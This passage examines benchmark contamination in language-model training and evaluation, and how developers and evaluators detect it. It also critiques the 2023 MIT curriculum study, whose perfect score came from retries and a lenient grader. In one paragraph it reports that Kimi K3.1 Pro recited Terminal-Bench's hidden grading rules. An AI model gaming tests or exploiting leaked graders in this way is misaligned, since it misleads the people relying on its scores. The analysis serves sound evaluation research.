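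Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite existing documents as additional training text. In *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a model writes whole textbooks from a pool of source documents. An audit of that pool found 5,320 records that shared at least one 13-word sequence with SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions. The researchers checked the finished books in the same way, but this check can miss exercises that the model has reworded, because they may no longer share a 13-word sequence with the original.

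Translation has a similar effect. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages from English documents, including educational and mathematical ones. NVIDIA prompted the main translating model to preserve mathematical expressions, so a translated problem keeps its formulas and answer. NVIDIA used only a small part of this text to train Nemotron 3.5 but plans to release all of it. Most of the English documents came from Nemotron-CC, a filtered web crawl that is also the source for *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training collection in 36 languages. The MultiSynt developers searched the English originals for benchmark questions before translating them. Searching before translation is better because a copied question is easier to recognise in its original language.

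The released benchmark is another source. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets. Even careful developers can then train on these copies. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish all its training data. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

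### How much each kind of exposure raises scores

Seeing a question without its answer in training seems to help a model little. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model's training data overlapped with three test sets because it contained the passages the questions were about. In every case the researchers inspected, the data did not contain the questions or answers. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) similarly notes that training text can match most of a question without revealing the answer.

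Altered copies of test examples in pretraining data can affect a model's score differently depending on how they were altered. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. A model without contamination gave exactly the right answer 41.8% of the time. The figure was 38.8% after pretraining on test examples with parts masked, 48.1% with reformatted examples and 52.7% with examples that had added noise.

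However, a question that enters the training data without an answer may gain one later. Developers often have a stronger model solve problems and then fine-tune on its solutions. They also use problems in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. A problem sheet without solutions is therefore a greater contamination risk in a fine-tuning set than on a web page.

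There is little evidence about the effect of training on answers without their questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a model can't connect an answer to a question that wasn't in its training data. Their argument is convincing for a bare list of numbers, but an instructor's solution contains much more than the final value.

Training on questions and answers together raises scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks. One of the six, called Minerva, is almost certainly OCWCourses under another name, because the training set's size fits a benchmark of 272 problems. The contaminated model scored 44.5% on it, compared with 34.0% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Even 1.2 million clean examples, 80 times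 as many, raised the score only to 37.5%. But the contaminated model still failed more than half of the problems it had trained on, so a mediocre score does not prove that a model is uncontaminated.

The evidence on near-duplicates is mixed. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested models pretrained on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems with solutions. The copies raised scores on the original questions. The gain disappeared on problems with new wording or different numbers, however many copies the training text contained, because the models had memorised the text without learning to solve the problems.

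Spiesberger and colleagues did the reverse, training on near-duplicates and testing on the originals. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or altered copies of one half, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested the model on both halves. MuSR contains long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries, and MBPP contains simple programming exercises. The ranges in the table cover different ways of altering the questions.

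| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: copied half | Exact copies: other half | Near-duplicates: copied half | Near-duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions it had not trained on, so it cannot simply have memorized answers. It probably learned how such puzzles work, perhaps with help from Claude's solutions. Near-duplicates helped less on MBPP and hardly at all on ZebraLogic, where one combination of changes made the model perform worse.

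The researchers also tried a more realistic amount of contamination, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near-duplicates of MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than after training without the near-duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse during training. The researchers extrapolated the amount of contamination from the number of near-duplicates of MBPP exercises in Olmo's data, but they found none for MuSR.

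Standard physics problems are probably more like the programming exercises in this respect, because generations of lecturers have set questions about a particle in a box. But no one appears to have published a count of near-duplicates for a coursework benchmark, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

The two studies are compatible. The MATH experiment repeated the same wording during pretraining, whereas Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on varied problems with full solutions, which teach a method better. Whether such training counts as cheating depends on what the score is meant to measure. A student who works through past papers is studying, but the mark reflects their skill at that kind of paper more than their knowledge of the whole subject. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar limit for MuSR, since scores on a related test stayed flat. This is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored close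 to chance on the related test to begin with.

### Do separate files and new wording protect QuantumBench?

Minami and colleagues accept that models may have trained on QuantumBench's sources, but they give two reasons to expect little harm. (They also report similar scores on a Japanese version, which is a test of finished models and tells us nothing directly about the training data.)

Minami and colleagues first argue that most of their sources keep problems and solutions in separate files, which would make exact pairs hard for a model to memorise. But LibreTexts, which supplied 93 of the questions, often prints an answer directly below the exercise. Some lecturers also copy each question into the solution sheet before solving it, so a single file contains the complete pair. Minami and colleagues do not report how many of their sources do this.

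A solution sheet may reveal the question even if it doesn't repeat it. In the instructor solution to the capacitor problem, the fraction $\frac{6 \times 3}{6 + 3}$ shows that there are two resistors in parallel, of 6 kΩ and 3 kΩ. Dividing the time constant, 40 ms, by their combined resistance, 2 kΩ, gives the capacitance, 20 µF. The formula $12\,e^{-t/\tau}$ gives the starting voltage, and "ln 100" shows that the problem uses the time taken to fall to 1% of that voltage. A reader can therefore reconstruct the whole problem from the solution. Not every solution reveals this much, but worked calculations usually repeat the numbers they start from.

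Storing problems and solutions in separate files also matters less once someone has paired them. SCP-116K shows that a program can do this on a large scale, and QuantumBench paired 769 problems with their solutions. The benchmark is now on GitHub, where later crawls can collect the questions and answers together. The argument from separate files is therefore reasonable for older models trained mainly on raw web pages, but much weaker for models trained since 2025.

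The second argument is that the researchers edited the questions and wrote all the options themselves. The MATH experiment supports this argument, because rewording the questions removed the benefit of exact copies. New options also make a memorized answer of "C" useless.

Rewording a question and writing new options gives fair protection against word-for-word recall but little against familiarity with the problem. The correct option still has to agree with the instructor solution. In the QuantumBench question about the light source and the mirror, a model that has memorized 0.25 mm from the original solution only has to find it in the list. Even partial memorization may be enough, since the model chooses from eight values and doesn't have to produce one. If the model has learned the method from similar problems, as Olmo 3 seems to have done with MuSR, the edits will make little difference.

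### How developers remove benchmark questions

Before training, many developers search their data for the benchmarks on which they plan to report scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, describes a typical method. A program searches the training documents for every eight-token sequence in each benchmark question. When it finds one, it extends the match as far as possible and scores it, giving more weight to rare sequences. The developers then remove the matching documents. They did this for the 18 benchmarks they report, and they acknowledge that the method will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

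Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published decontamination methods on near-duplicates they had already found in Olmo's training data. No method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the near-duplicates of problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and only 0.6% of those from MBPP.

Searching for shared word sequences can miss most contamination. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another report on an open model, first searched for eight-word sequences shared between training data and mathematics and science benchmarks. This found 26 contaminated pairs, each made up of a training example and a benchmark question. The report then compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and checked the closest matches by hand. This found 42 more pairs, so the word search had found only 38% of the total. Manual checking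 is feasible for a few hundred competition problems but would be very slow for thousands of questions.

NVIDIA's method for Nemotron 3.5 replaces the manual check with a judge model. A program first reduces each training example to its problem statement, then uses shared word sequences and embeddings to select possible matches from the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 compares the two texts in each likely pair and rates how unfair an advantage the training example would give. NVIDIA removes an example if the judge finds a severe case of copying, paraphrase, or a leaked answer or method.

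The search removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data it covered. These matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks on NVIDIA's list, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Several MATH-500 problems had been translated into Chinese, and some of the translations asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, which changes an answer of 3/8 to 11. Such a problem shares almost no word sequences with the original and has a different answer, but a model that learns to solve it has learned to solve the original too. NVIDIA removed these examples before training, so they show what other developers may miss and are not evidence that Nemotron's scores are inflated.

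To measure what the method misses, NVIDIA disguised questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways and mixed them with unrelated questions. The judge caught 87.5% of the disguised questions from Terminal-Bench, which has long descriptions of computer tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA. It wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions. Word overlap alone found about a quarter of the disguised questions. GPQA's short multiple-choice questions are more like QuantumBench's, so the 79.1% figure is probably the better guide for coursework. The most abstract rewrites were harder to detect, and the full method found 65% of those made from GPQA questions.

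Coursework benchmarks would get less protection than these figures suggest. NVIDIA's list of 30 doesn't include QuantumBench, CFE-Bench, OCWCourses or U-MATH, and developers have little reason to search for a benchmark they don't report. The method also covers only post-training data, whereas course pages mostly enter during pretraining. Because it compares only problem statements, it would also miss a worked solution whose accompanying prompt did not resemble the benchmark question.

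Even a developer who searches the pretraining data for a coursework benchmark would probably leave the original course page in place, because editing a question to stand alone makes it harder to trace to its source. The edited capacitor question and the original problem sheet describe the same circuit, but the longest sequence they share is "At t = 0", which is four tokens if the equals sign counts as one. A search for eight-token sequences would find copies of the published benchmark but not the original page.

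QuantumBench offers a way around this because its data include the web address of each source. A developer could exclude those pages without comparing any text, but this would not remove copies on other sites, translations or rewritten versions. The same course sites also hold the lecture notes, which are among the best material for teaching a model quantum physics. To keep them, a developer would have to separate the problem sets and solutions from the rest of the course.

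## Testing whether a model has already seen the questions

Evaluators can look for contamination in the training data, if they have access to it, or in the model's output. Showing that a model has seen a question is easier than showing that this raised its score. A model may fail a question that appeared many times in its training data, or solve one that it could have solved without having seen it.

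### Searching the training text

The most direct test is to compare each question with the training documents and read the closest matches. Minerva's developers did this in 2022 for MATH, a set of competition problems. They took the problems that the middle-sized Minerva model had solved and chose the 100 on which its repeated attempts agreed most, because a memorised answer should come out the same nearly every time. A program compared each problem and its answer with 500-character chunks of the mathematical web pages in the training data, and scored each comparison with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The developers read the 250 documents with the highest scores. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

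A match would have shown that the model had been exposed to a problem, though not that it remembered the solution. Finding no match does not rule out exposure, because the search covered only the mathematical web pages in the training data, and BLEU, like other measures of word overlap, easily misses reworded problems.

Minerva's developers ran this check and two others on MATH, but not on OCWCourses. OCWCourses comes from MIT's public course pages, which a collection of mathematical web pages could easily include. The three checks therefore provide little evidence about whether Minerva had already seen the coursework problems, on which it scored 17.6%.

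### Measuring the contamination gap

Outsiders who can't search the training data can compare scores instead. The contamination gap is a model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on matched items that it cannot have seen. If the model scores $a$ on $n$ original items and $b$ on $m$ new ones, the gap and its 95% margin of error are

$$G = a - b, \qquad \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{b(1-b)}{m}}$$

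Suppose a model answers 80% of QuantumBench's 769 questions correctly, but only 74% of 200 new questions on the same topics. The 6-point gap could be due to chance, because its 95% margin of error is 6.7 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the smaller set. With 769 new questions, the margin would shrink to 4.2 points, and the same gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The margin doesn't account for differences in difficulty. If the new questions are slightly harder, a model that has never seen either set will also show a gap. A good control is a model trained before the benchmark's sources went online. If that model loses 5 points on the new questions, contamination can explain only 1 point of the 6-point gap.

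A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. A model that could solve 97% of the questions unaided can gain at most three points from having seen them, so the test becomes less sensitive as models improve.

### Changing the numbers or the wording

Changing the numbers is an easy way to get matched items. If the capacitor in the earlier example is 30 µF instead of 20 µF, the correct answer rises from 184 to 276 milliseconds. A model that still answers 184 has very probably recalled the old answer. Other wrong answers are less informative, since they could be ordinary mistakes.

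For their second check, Minerva's developers took 20 random problems that the model had solved and changed the wording or the numbers of each. The model's accuracy was similar on both versions. But the sample was small. If the model had memorised 5% of the problems it solved, there would be a 36% chance that the sample contained none of them.

Some universities have software that can produce thousands of new versions of questions. *UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 undergraduate mathematics problems, in three versions each, from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which gives students different numbers so that they can't copy from each other. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best of the 23 models tested, solved 68.0% of the problems in each version but only 56.3% in all three.

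Xu and colleagues call the difference of 11.7 points the reasoning gap, and regard a gap of zero as a sign of true reasoning. The gap doesn't measure contamination, because a model can be unreliable without having seen any of the questions. For example, a model would get exactly o1-mini's scores if it always solved 52.4% of the problems, had an even chance on each version of another 31.2%, and never solved the rest.

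The nearly identical scores on the three versions are not evidence against contamination either. The versions came from the same system and were published together, so there is no reason to expect a model to have seen one more than the others. A better test would compare them with an unpublished fourth version. Xu and colleagues plan to release more versions once the leading open models do well on the current ones.

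They also deliberately contaminated Llama 3 8B by mixing part of one version into its fine-tuning data. The reasoning gap rose from 3.43 points with 5% of that version to 4.64 points with 20%. This is a small change for such a large leak, partly because a gain on one version raises the average of the three by only a third as much. Comparing the leaked version directly with the other two would have been more sensitive.

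Much larger drops have appeared in programming. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the modified ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have seen the original tasks, or their developers may have trained them on very similar ones. The modified tasks may also be harder, and it is difficult to know how much of the drop the added difficulty explains without testing a model that predates the originals.

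If changing the questions doesn't affect a model's score, the evaluator can rule out simple recall of the answers but not familiarity with the problems. The method also works better for some kinds of coursework than others. Most of QuantumBench's questions are algebraic, and many of these probably have few numbers to change. Renaming the symbols is unlikely to disguise a well-known derivation, and changing the physical set-up can make the question easier or harder.

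### Using examinations from after the training cutoff

Universities write new exams every term, so coursework is a natural source of unseen questions. Drori and colleagues included three such exams from MIT in their study of machine-learning finals. On the parts that didn't need an image, course staff gave the models an average of 63.3%, compared with 70.8% for students. The models could therefore do reasonably well on exams they had not seen.

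This does not show whether the models did better on exams they might have seen. The grades for each exam paper allow a rough comparison with the five MIT finals from 2017 to 2019. The table uses only the runs without solved examples, because those examples came from earlier finals, which share some questions with later ones. The averages and differences were calculated from the published grades.

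| Model | Five finals, 2017–2019 | Three finals, 2021–2022 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 46.6% | 48.7% | −2.1 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 57.5% | 55.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.4% | 51.2% | +7.2 |
| Codex | 29.0% | 34.2% | −5.2 |

Two of the models did better on the older papers and two did better on the newer ones. ChatGPT's average was seven points lower on the three newer papers, which could easily be chance, since its grades on the five older papers ranged from 49% to 73%. The comparison gives no good evidence of contamination, but it could not have detected a moderate amount.

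More exams would reduce the effect of chance but not of changes in the course. If the lecturers set harder questions or add new topics, the gap will change even for a model that has seen none of the papers. Student grades on the same parts can help correct for this, although a question that becomes harder for students doesn't always become harder for a model.

The relevant date for an exam is when its questions first went online, which may be long after students sat it. For the model, it is the end of all its training, including fine-tuning. Exams only stay unseen for a while, and models built in 2026 could have been trained on all three of the later finals.

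### Writing a matched set from scratch

The most careful comparison of this kind uses primary-school arithmetic. GSM8K is a public set of word problems that developers have used to report progress since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues (not the team behind the MIT curriculum study) built a private counterpart, GSM1k. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from language models.

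Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved the problem without seeing the intended answer. A further audit left 1,375. The researchers then discarded 170 more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with big numbers. This left 1,205 problems. The researchers paid annotators about $180,000, or roughly $150 per final problem.

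Zhang and colleagues tested whether the new problems matched GSM8K. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and rewarded them for finding the new one. People found it 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a separate test, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two early models chosen because they should not have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

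Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. With sets of this size and a score of around 80%, the margin of error is about 3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the largest gaps. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did better on GSM8K, which also suggests that the gaps aren't due to chance. But even these models could solve new problems. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k and still got more than half of it right.

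The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems even without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for just one model.

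They also examined whether contamination had caused the gaps. A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was fairly weak (0.36, where 1 is a perfect match), and some models fitted the pattern badly. Two versions of Mixtral 8x22B, one fine-tuned to follow instructions, had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models but similar gaps.

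The Llemma models' training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, yet the models scored almost as well on matched questions as on GSM8K itself. Conversely, a developer can produce a gap between the two scores without leaking any questions, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of the model does best on GSM8K. A gap therefore shows that the original score overstates the model's general skill, but it doesn't show why.

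Writing new questions that are as hard as the existing ones would be more difficult for university coursework than for arithmetic word problems. Almost any adult can write and check a problem about buying shares, but a new quantum field theory problem needs a specialist, and counting additions and multiplications wouldn't show whether it is as hard as the original.

### Asking a model to restore missing text

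A model that has memorised a text can often write it out, so Minerva's developers used their third check to compare the model's solutions with MATH's reference solutions. The model made 256 attempts at each of the 5,000 test problems. On 160 problems, at least one correct attempt had a BLEU score of 80 or more out of 100 against the reference solution. These were mostly short solutions, which two people might easily write the same way. When the researchers removed the attempts most similar to the reference solutions and took the most common answer among the rest, accuracy changed little. Copied reference solutions therefore don't explain the model's accuracy, though it could still have memorised a final answer or someone else's solution.

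Another approach is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to guess it. A solver can work out the correct option from the question, but a wrong option is usually one of many possibilities. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, showing them the question and the options before the hidden one. They used only questions with short options, so that it was fair to require an exact match. All three models guessed much more successfully on three older benchmarks than on new questions about machine learning and finance, which language models had written from textbooks.

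Gemini and Claude helped write the new questions. This probably made the hidden options easier for them to guess, so their low success rates on those questions are quite convincing. The high rates on the older benchmarks are harder to interpret, because some options are predictable. For example, the last option in the QuantumBench question about a light source above a mirror is 1.00 mm, and the options before it include 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 mm. A model could complete that series without having seen the question. Islam and colleagues suggest that similar patterns explain the few correct guesses on their questions.

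This test would detect exposure to the published QuantumBench but not to its sources, because Minami and colleagues wrote the options. To test for exposure to an MIT problem sheet, an evaluator would have to hide part of the original sheet.

Qin and colleagues gave models even less help. They tested four base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark. The evaluation program normally stops a model after its answer, but here the model kept writing up to a fixed length, and a program checked whether it had produced other questions from the same test set.

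A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any options or accompanying text and the reference answer. Only differences in spacing and capital letters were allowed. Questions that appeared in the prompt did not count. The table gives the share of each test set that leaked for seven of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
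|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 0% | 0% | 0% | <0.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

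Baidu's ERNIE model sometimes went on to generate the next items in a test set in their published order, and it reproduced a spelling mistake from one HumanEval problem. Both behaviors are very hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test set.

Long exact matches do not always prove that a model has already seen the questions. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a set of sentence pairs that differ by one word, because a model given one sentence can predict the other. Coursework items that share an introduction, such as the two made from the capacitor problem, could cause false positives for the same reason.

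Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score over the 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

The Anti-Hack score is too harsh to serve as an estimate of what ERNIE would have scored without the leak, because the model could surely have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. The published figures also let readers calculate ERNIE's accuracy separately for the leaked questions and the others.

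| Benchmark | Share leaked | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 76% | 50% |

On the two easier benchmarks, ERNIE did nearly as well on questions it had not reproduced as on those it had. On GPQA, it scored 26 points higher on the questions it had reproduced, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on all of GPQA, close to ERNIE's accuracy on the questions that did not leak. The leaked questions may be easier than the rest, which Qin and colleagues could check by comparing the other models' scores on leaked and unleaked questions. If they are not easier, the leak probably raised ERNIE's accuracy much more on hard science questions than on easy ones, which would make leaks a bigger problem for difficult coursework benchmarks.

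A model with a low leak rate may still have seen the questions. The strict rule misses rewordings and translations, and for some benchmarks the model could write only 256 tokens, too few for many long questions. The method also works best on base models, which many companies don't release. The 20 benchmarks did not include QuantumBench, CFE-Bench or OCWCourses. Evaluators could adapt the method by giving a base model the first two problems on an old MIT problem sheet and checking whether it writes the third.

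Qin and colleagues repeated a test for hidden grading rules on finished models. They used Terminal-Bench, which gives models computer tasks and checks the results against rules that the models don't see. They asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received for each task. On 34 of 66 tasks, the list included a hidden rule that was not in the instructions, compared with 6 of 66 for the earlier Kimi K3. For example, one task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test required.

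Singers' ranges are fairly standard, so an informed guess might sometimes match. A language model also decided what counted as a hidden rule, and may have made mistakes. But neither problem easily explains why the newer model did this so much more often than its predecessor.

### Translating the benchmark

Minami and colleagues tested models on a Japanese version of QuantumBench and found scores very similar to those on the English original. They conclude that the models are not merely recalling memorised question-answer pairs, because a model that had memorised the English text should lose that advantage in Japanese.

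The result is evidence against the model relying on memory of the exact English wording. It is much weaker evidence against the model having memorised the answers, because 719 of the 769 questions require a calculation, and a number or formula looks much the same in English and Japanese. A model that remembers an answer only has to recognise the problem, and a model that understands Japanese well enough to solve a quantum physics question can probably recognise the problem in Japanese.

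The models may also have seen translations of the questions. NVIDIA's training data included some MATH-500 problems in Chinese, so an evaluator can't assume that a translated question is new to the model.

A lower score in Japanese would not have proved contamination either, because the model might be worse at Japanese or the translator might have made mistakes. Translation is therefore a poor test unless the evaluator knows how much the change of language affects scores on questions the model has not seen.

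To check how much the Japanese result shows, researchers could fine-tune an open model on half of QuantumBench in English, with the answers, and then test it on both halves in both languages. If its Japanese scores improved much more on the half it had trained on, the model would be applying what it had memorized in English to the Japanese questions, and similar scores in the two languages would be little evidence that a model hadn't seen the questions. If it improved only in English, Minami and colleagues' argument would be much stronger.

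The main text of the CFE-Bench paper reports no contamination test, although the problems came from public web pages. A reasonable first test would compare a model's score on these problems with its score on newer exams by the same instructors, since the style and grading could stay the same. But with 100 new problems and scores of around 60%, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be almost 11 points, so the test would detect only a very large effect.

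## Answers that reach the model during the test

A model can receive answers during the test even if none of the benchmark's questions were in its training data. The evaluator may accidentally put a solution in the prompt, or let the model keep trying until a reply is marked correct. A model with web access may also find the lecturer's solution sheet.

### The MIT curriculum study

The first two problems arose in the MIT curriculum study of June 2023. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,550 question parts from 30 courses and randomly selected a test set of 288 that did not depend on images. They reported that GPT-4 solved all 288 with suitable prompting.

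GPT-4 first answered each question without help. The program then asked GPT-4 to compare the reply with the instructor solution and grade it out of five. Anything below five counted as a failure, and only failed questions went on to the next stage. For these, the program searched the dataset for the three most similar questions and added them and their solutions to the prompt. If that failed, it also asked the model to reason step by step, and then to criticise and improve its own answer. Finally, it ran the attempts with GPT-4 playing different experts in the subject.

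GPT-4's first answers scored 90%. The solved examples raised the total to 93%, step-by-step reasoning to 95%, self-criticism to 97% and the experts to 100%.

The test program, part of which appears in a Chinese news report, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), allowed up to five graded attempts for each of three experts, or fifteen per question. The instructor solution determined when the attempts stopped, so information about the right answer reached the model indirectly. One of the follow-up prompts also included a statement that the model's previous answer was incorrect.

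### How retries turn grading errors into a perfect score

Suppose that a model can solve a share $p$ of the questions and never solves the rest. The grader accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. If the model gets $k$ independent attempts at each question, its expected score is

$$s = p + (1-p)\left[1 - (1-f)^k\right]$$

The table shows the result for a model that can really solve 60% of the questions.

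| Chance of accepting a wrong answer | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 20% | 68% | 87% | 99% |
| 30% | 72% | 93% | 99.8% |

A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers adds 12 points to the score with one attempt and almost 40 with fifteen, enough to make a perfect score on a 288-question test more likely than not. Retries can only raise the score, because the program tries again after a rejection but never rechecks an accepted answer.

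Retries would inflate the score even with a perfect grader. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that never repeats a rejected option will find the right one by its fourth attempt. According to 新智元, multiple-choice questions made up 16% of the test set, or about 46 questions.

### What three students found

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three final-year students in MIT's EECS department, read the paper on 16 June 2023, the day after its release, and soon published a critique. They compared GPT-4 to a student "fed the answers to a test right before taking it".

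At least ten of the questions, about 4% of the test set, were unsolvable, according to 新智元's detailed retelling of the critique. One asked for a comparison of two disks in a "variation on problem 2", but problem 2 was missing. Another was a statement with no question in it. If ten questions were unsolvable, a valid score could not have been higher than 96.5%, so the reported 100% was a sign that something had gone wrong.

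The students also found 14 duplicates among the 288 questions, some differing by only a few characters. Duplicates are a particular problem when a procedure looks for similar solved questions, because the most similar one may be the test question itself.

To see how often this happened, the students measured the longest run of characters that each test question $q$ shared with each of its three examples $e_1, e_2, e_3$. They divided this by the length of the shorter text and kept the highest result:

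$$\text{overlap}(q) = \max_{i} \frac{\text{LCS}(q, e_i)}{\min(|q|, |e_i|)}$$

An overlap of 1 means that one text contains all of the other. Many questions had very high overlaps, and some examples matched the test question word for word. Two parts of one problem can share a long introduction and ask for different things, so a high overlap doesn't always mean the answer leaked. But the solution to one part often contains a result the other needs.

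The program's function for answering without examples also swapped two inputs, so the prompt told GPT-4 that it was the exam question and gave it an expert's name as the question to answer. GPT-4 may often have answered the exam question anyway, since it was still in the prompt, but this was not the procedure that the paper described.

To check the grading, Chowdhuri and colleagues reran the test without examples and had people mark the replies. After 96 questions, about 58% of the answers were correct and 32% were incorrect. The remaining 10% were either mostly correct or answers to invalid questions. Outside volunteers with PhD-level expertise had done some of the marking, which was unfinished, and the students had not yet double-checked the grades.

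Lenient grading seems to have inflated the score more than the leaked examples did. GPT-4's first answers, written without examples to copy from, already scored 90% in the original study, and all the later stages together added ten points. The students' figure is only 68%, even if the whole doubtful 10% counts as correct. If GPT-4's original answers were about as good as the new ones, the automatic grader must have accepted roughly two thirds of the wrong answers.

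If its mistakes had been independent, a grader that lenient would have accepted an answer to nearly every question by the third attempt. The reported score rose more slowly, so the grader probably tended to give the same verdict on similar answers to the same question. The table above therefore exaggerates how quickly retries raise a score, but fifteen attempts still gave the grader many chances to accept a wrong answer.

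Another of the study's results should have raised doubts about the grading. Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 89% of the 147 parts with image answers in a larger set of 3,825 parts. GPT-4 produced only text at the time. It could have written a program to draw a graph, but a grader that only reads the program can easily miss a mistake in the graph.

### The withdrawal, and MIT's 2026 report

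Three of the paper's fifteen authors, professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, issued a statement on 24 June 2023. As quoted by Wccftech (2023), they said that Iddo Drori had posted the paper "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and despite warnings about problems that needed correcting. The statement ended by saying that GPT-4 "cannot get an MIT degree."

Drori withdrew the paper the same day. In his notice, he mentioned only the lack of permission to release the data and a model fine-tuned on them. According to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), Solar-Lezama told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that MIT's instructors had not given permission to use their materials, although Drori had assured him that they had. The evidence that the score was wrong therefore comes from the students' critique and the published program, not from the withdrawal.

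Three years later, a committee at the same university reached a conclusion that sounds similar to the withdrawn claim. It reported in August 2026 that generative AI can already produce credible solutions or reasonable responses to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, including proofs, essays and programs (MIT, 2026).

This is very plausible given what models can do in 2026, but it doesn't show that the 2023 measurement was right. The committee was describing much newer models, and a credible solution can still be wrong. The committee drew on surveys, meetings and listening sessions with staff and students, and its account of its work doesn't mention any graded test of a model.

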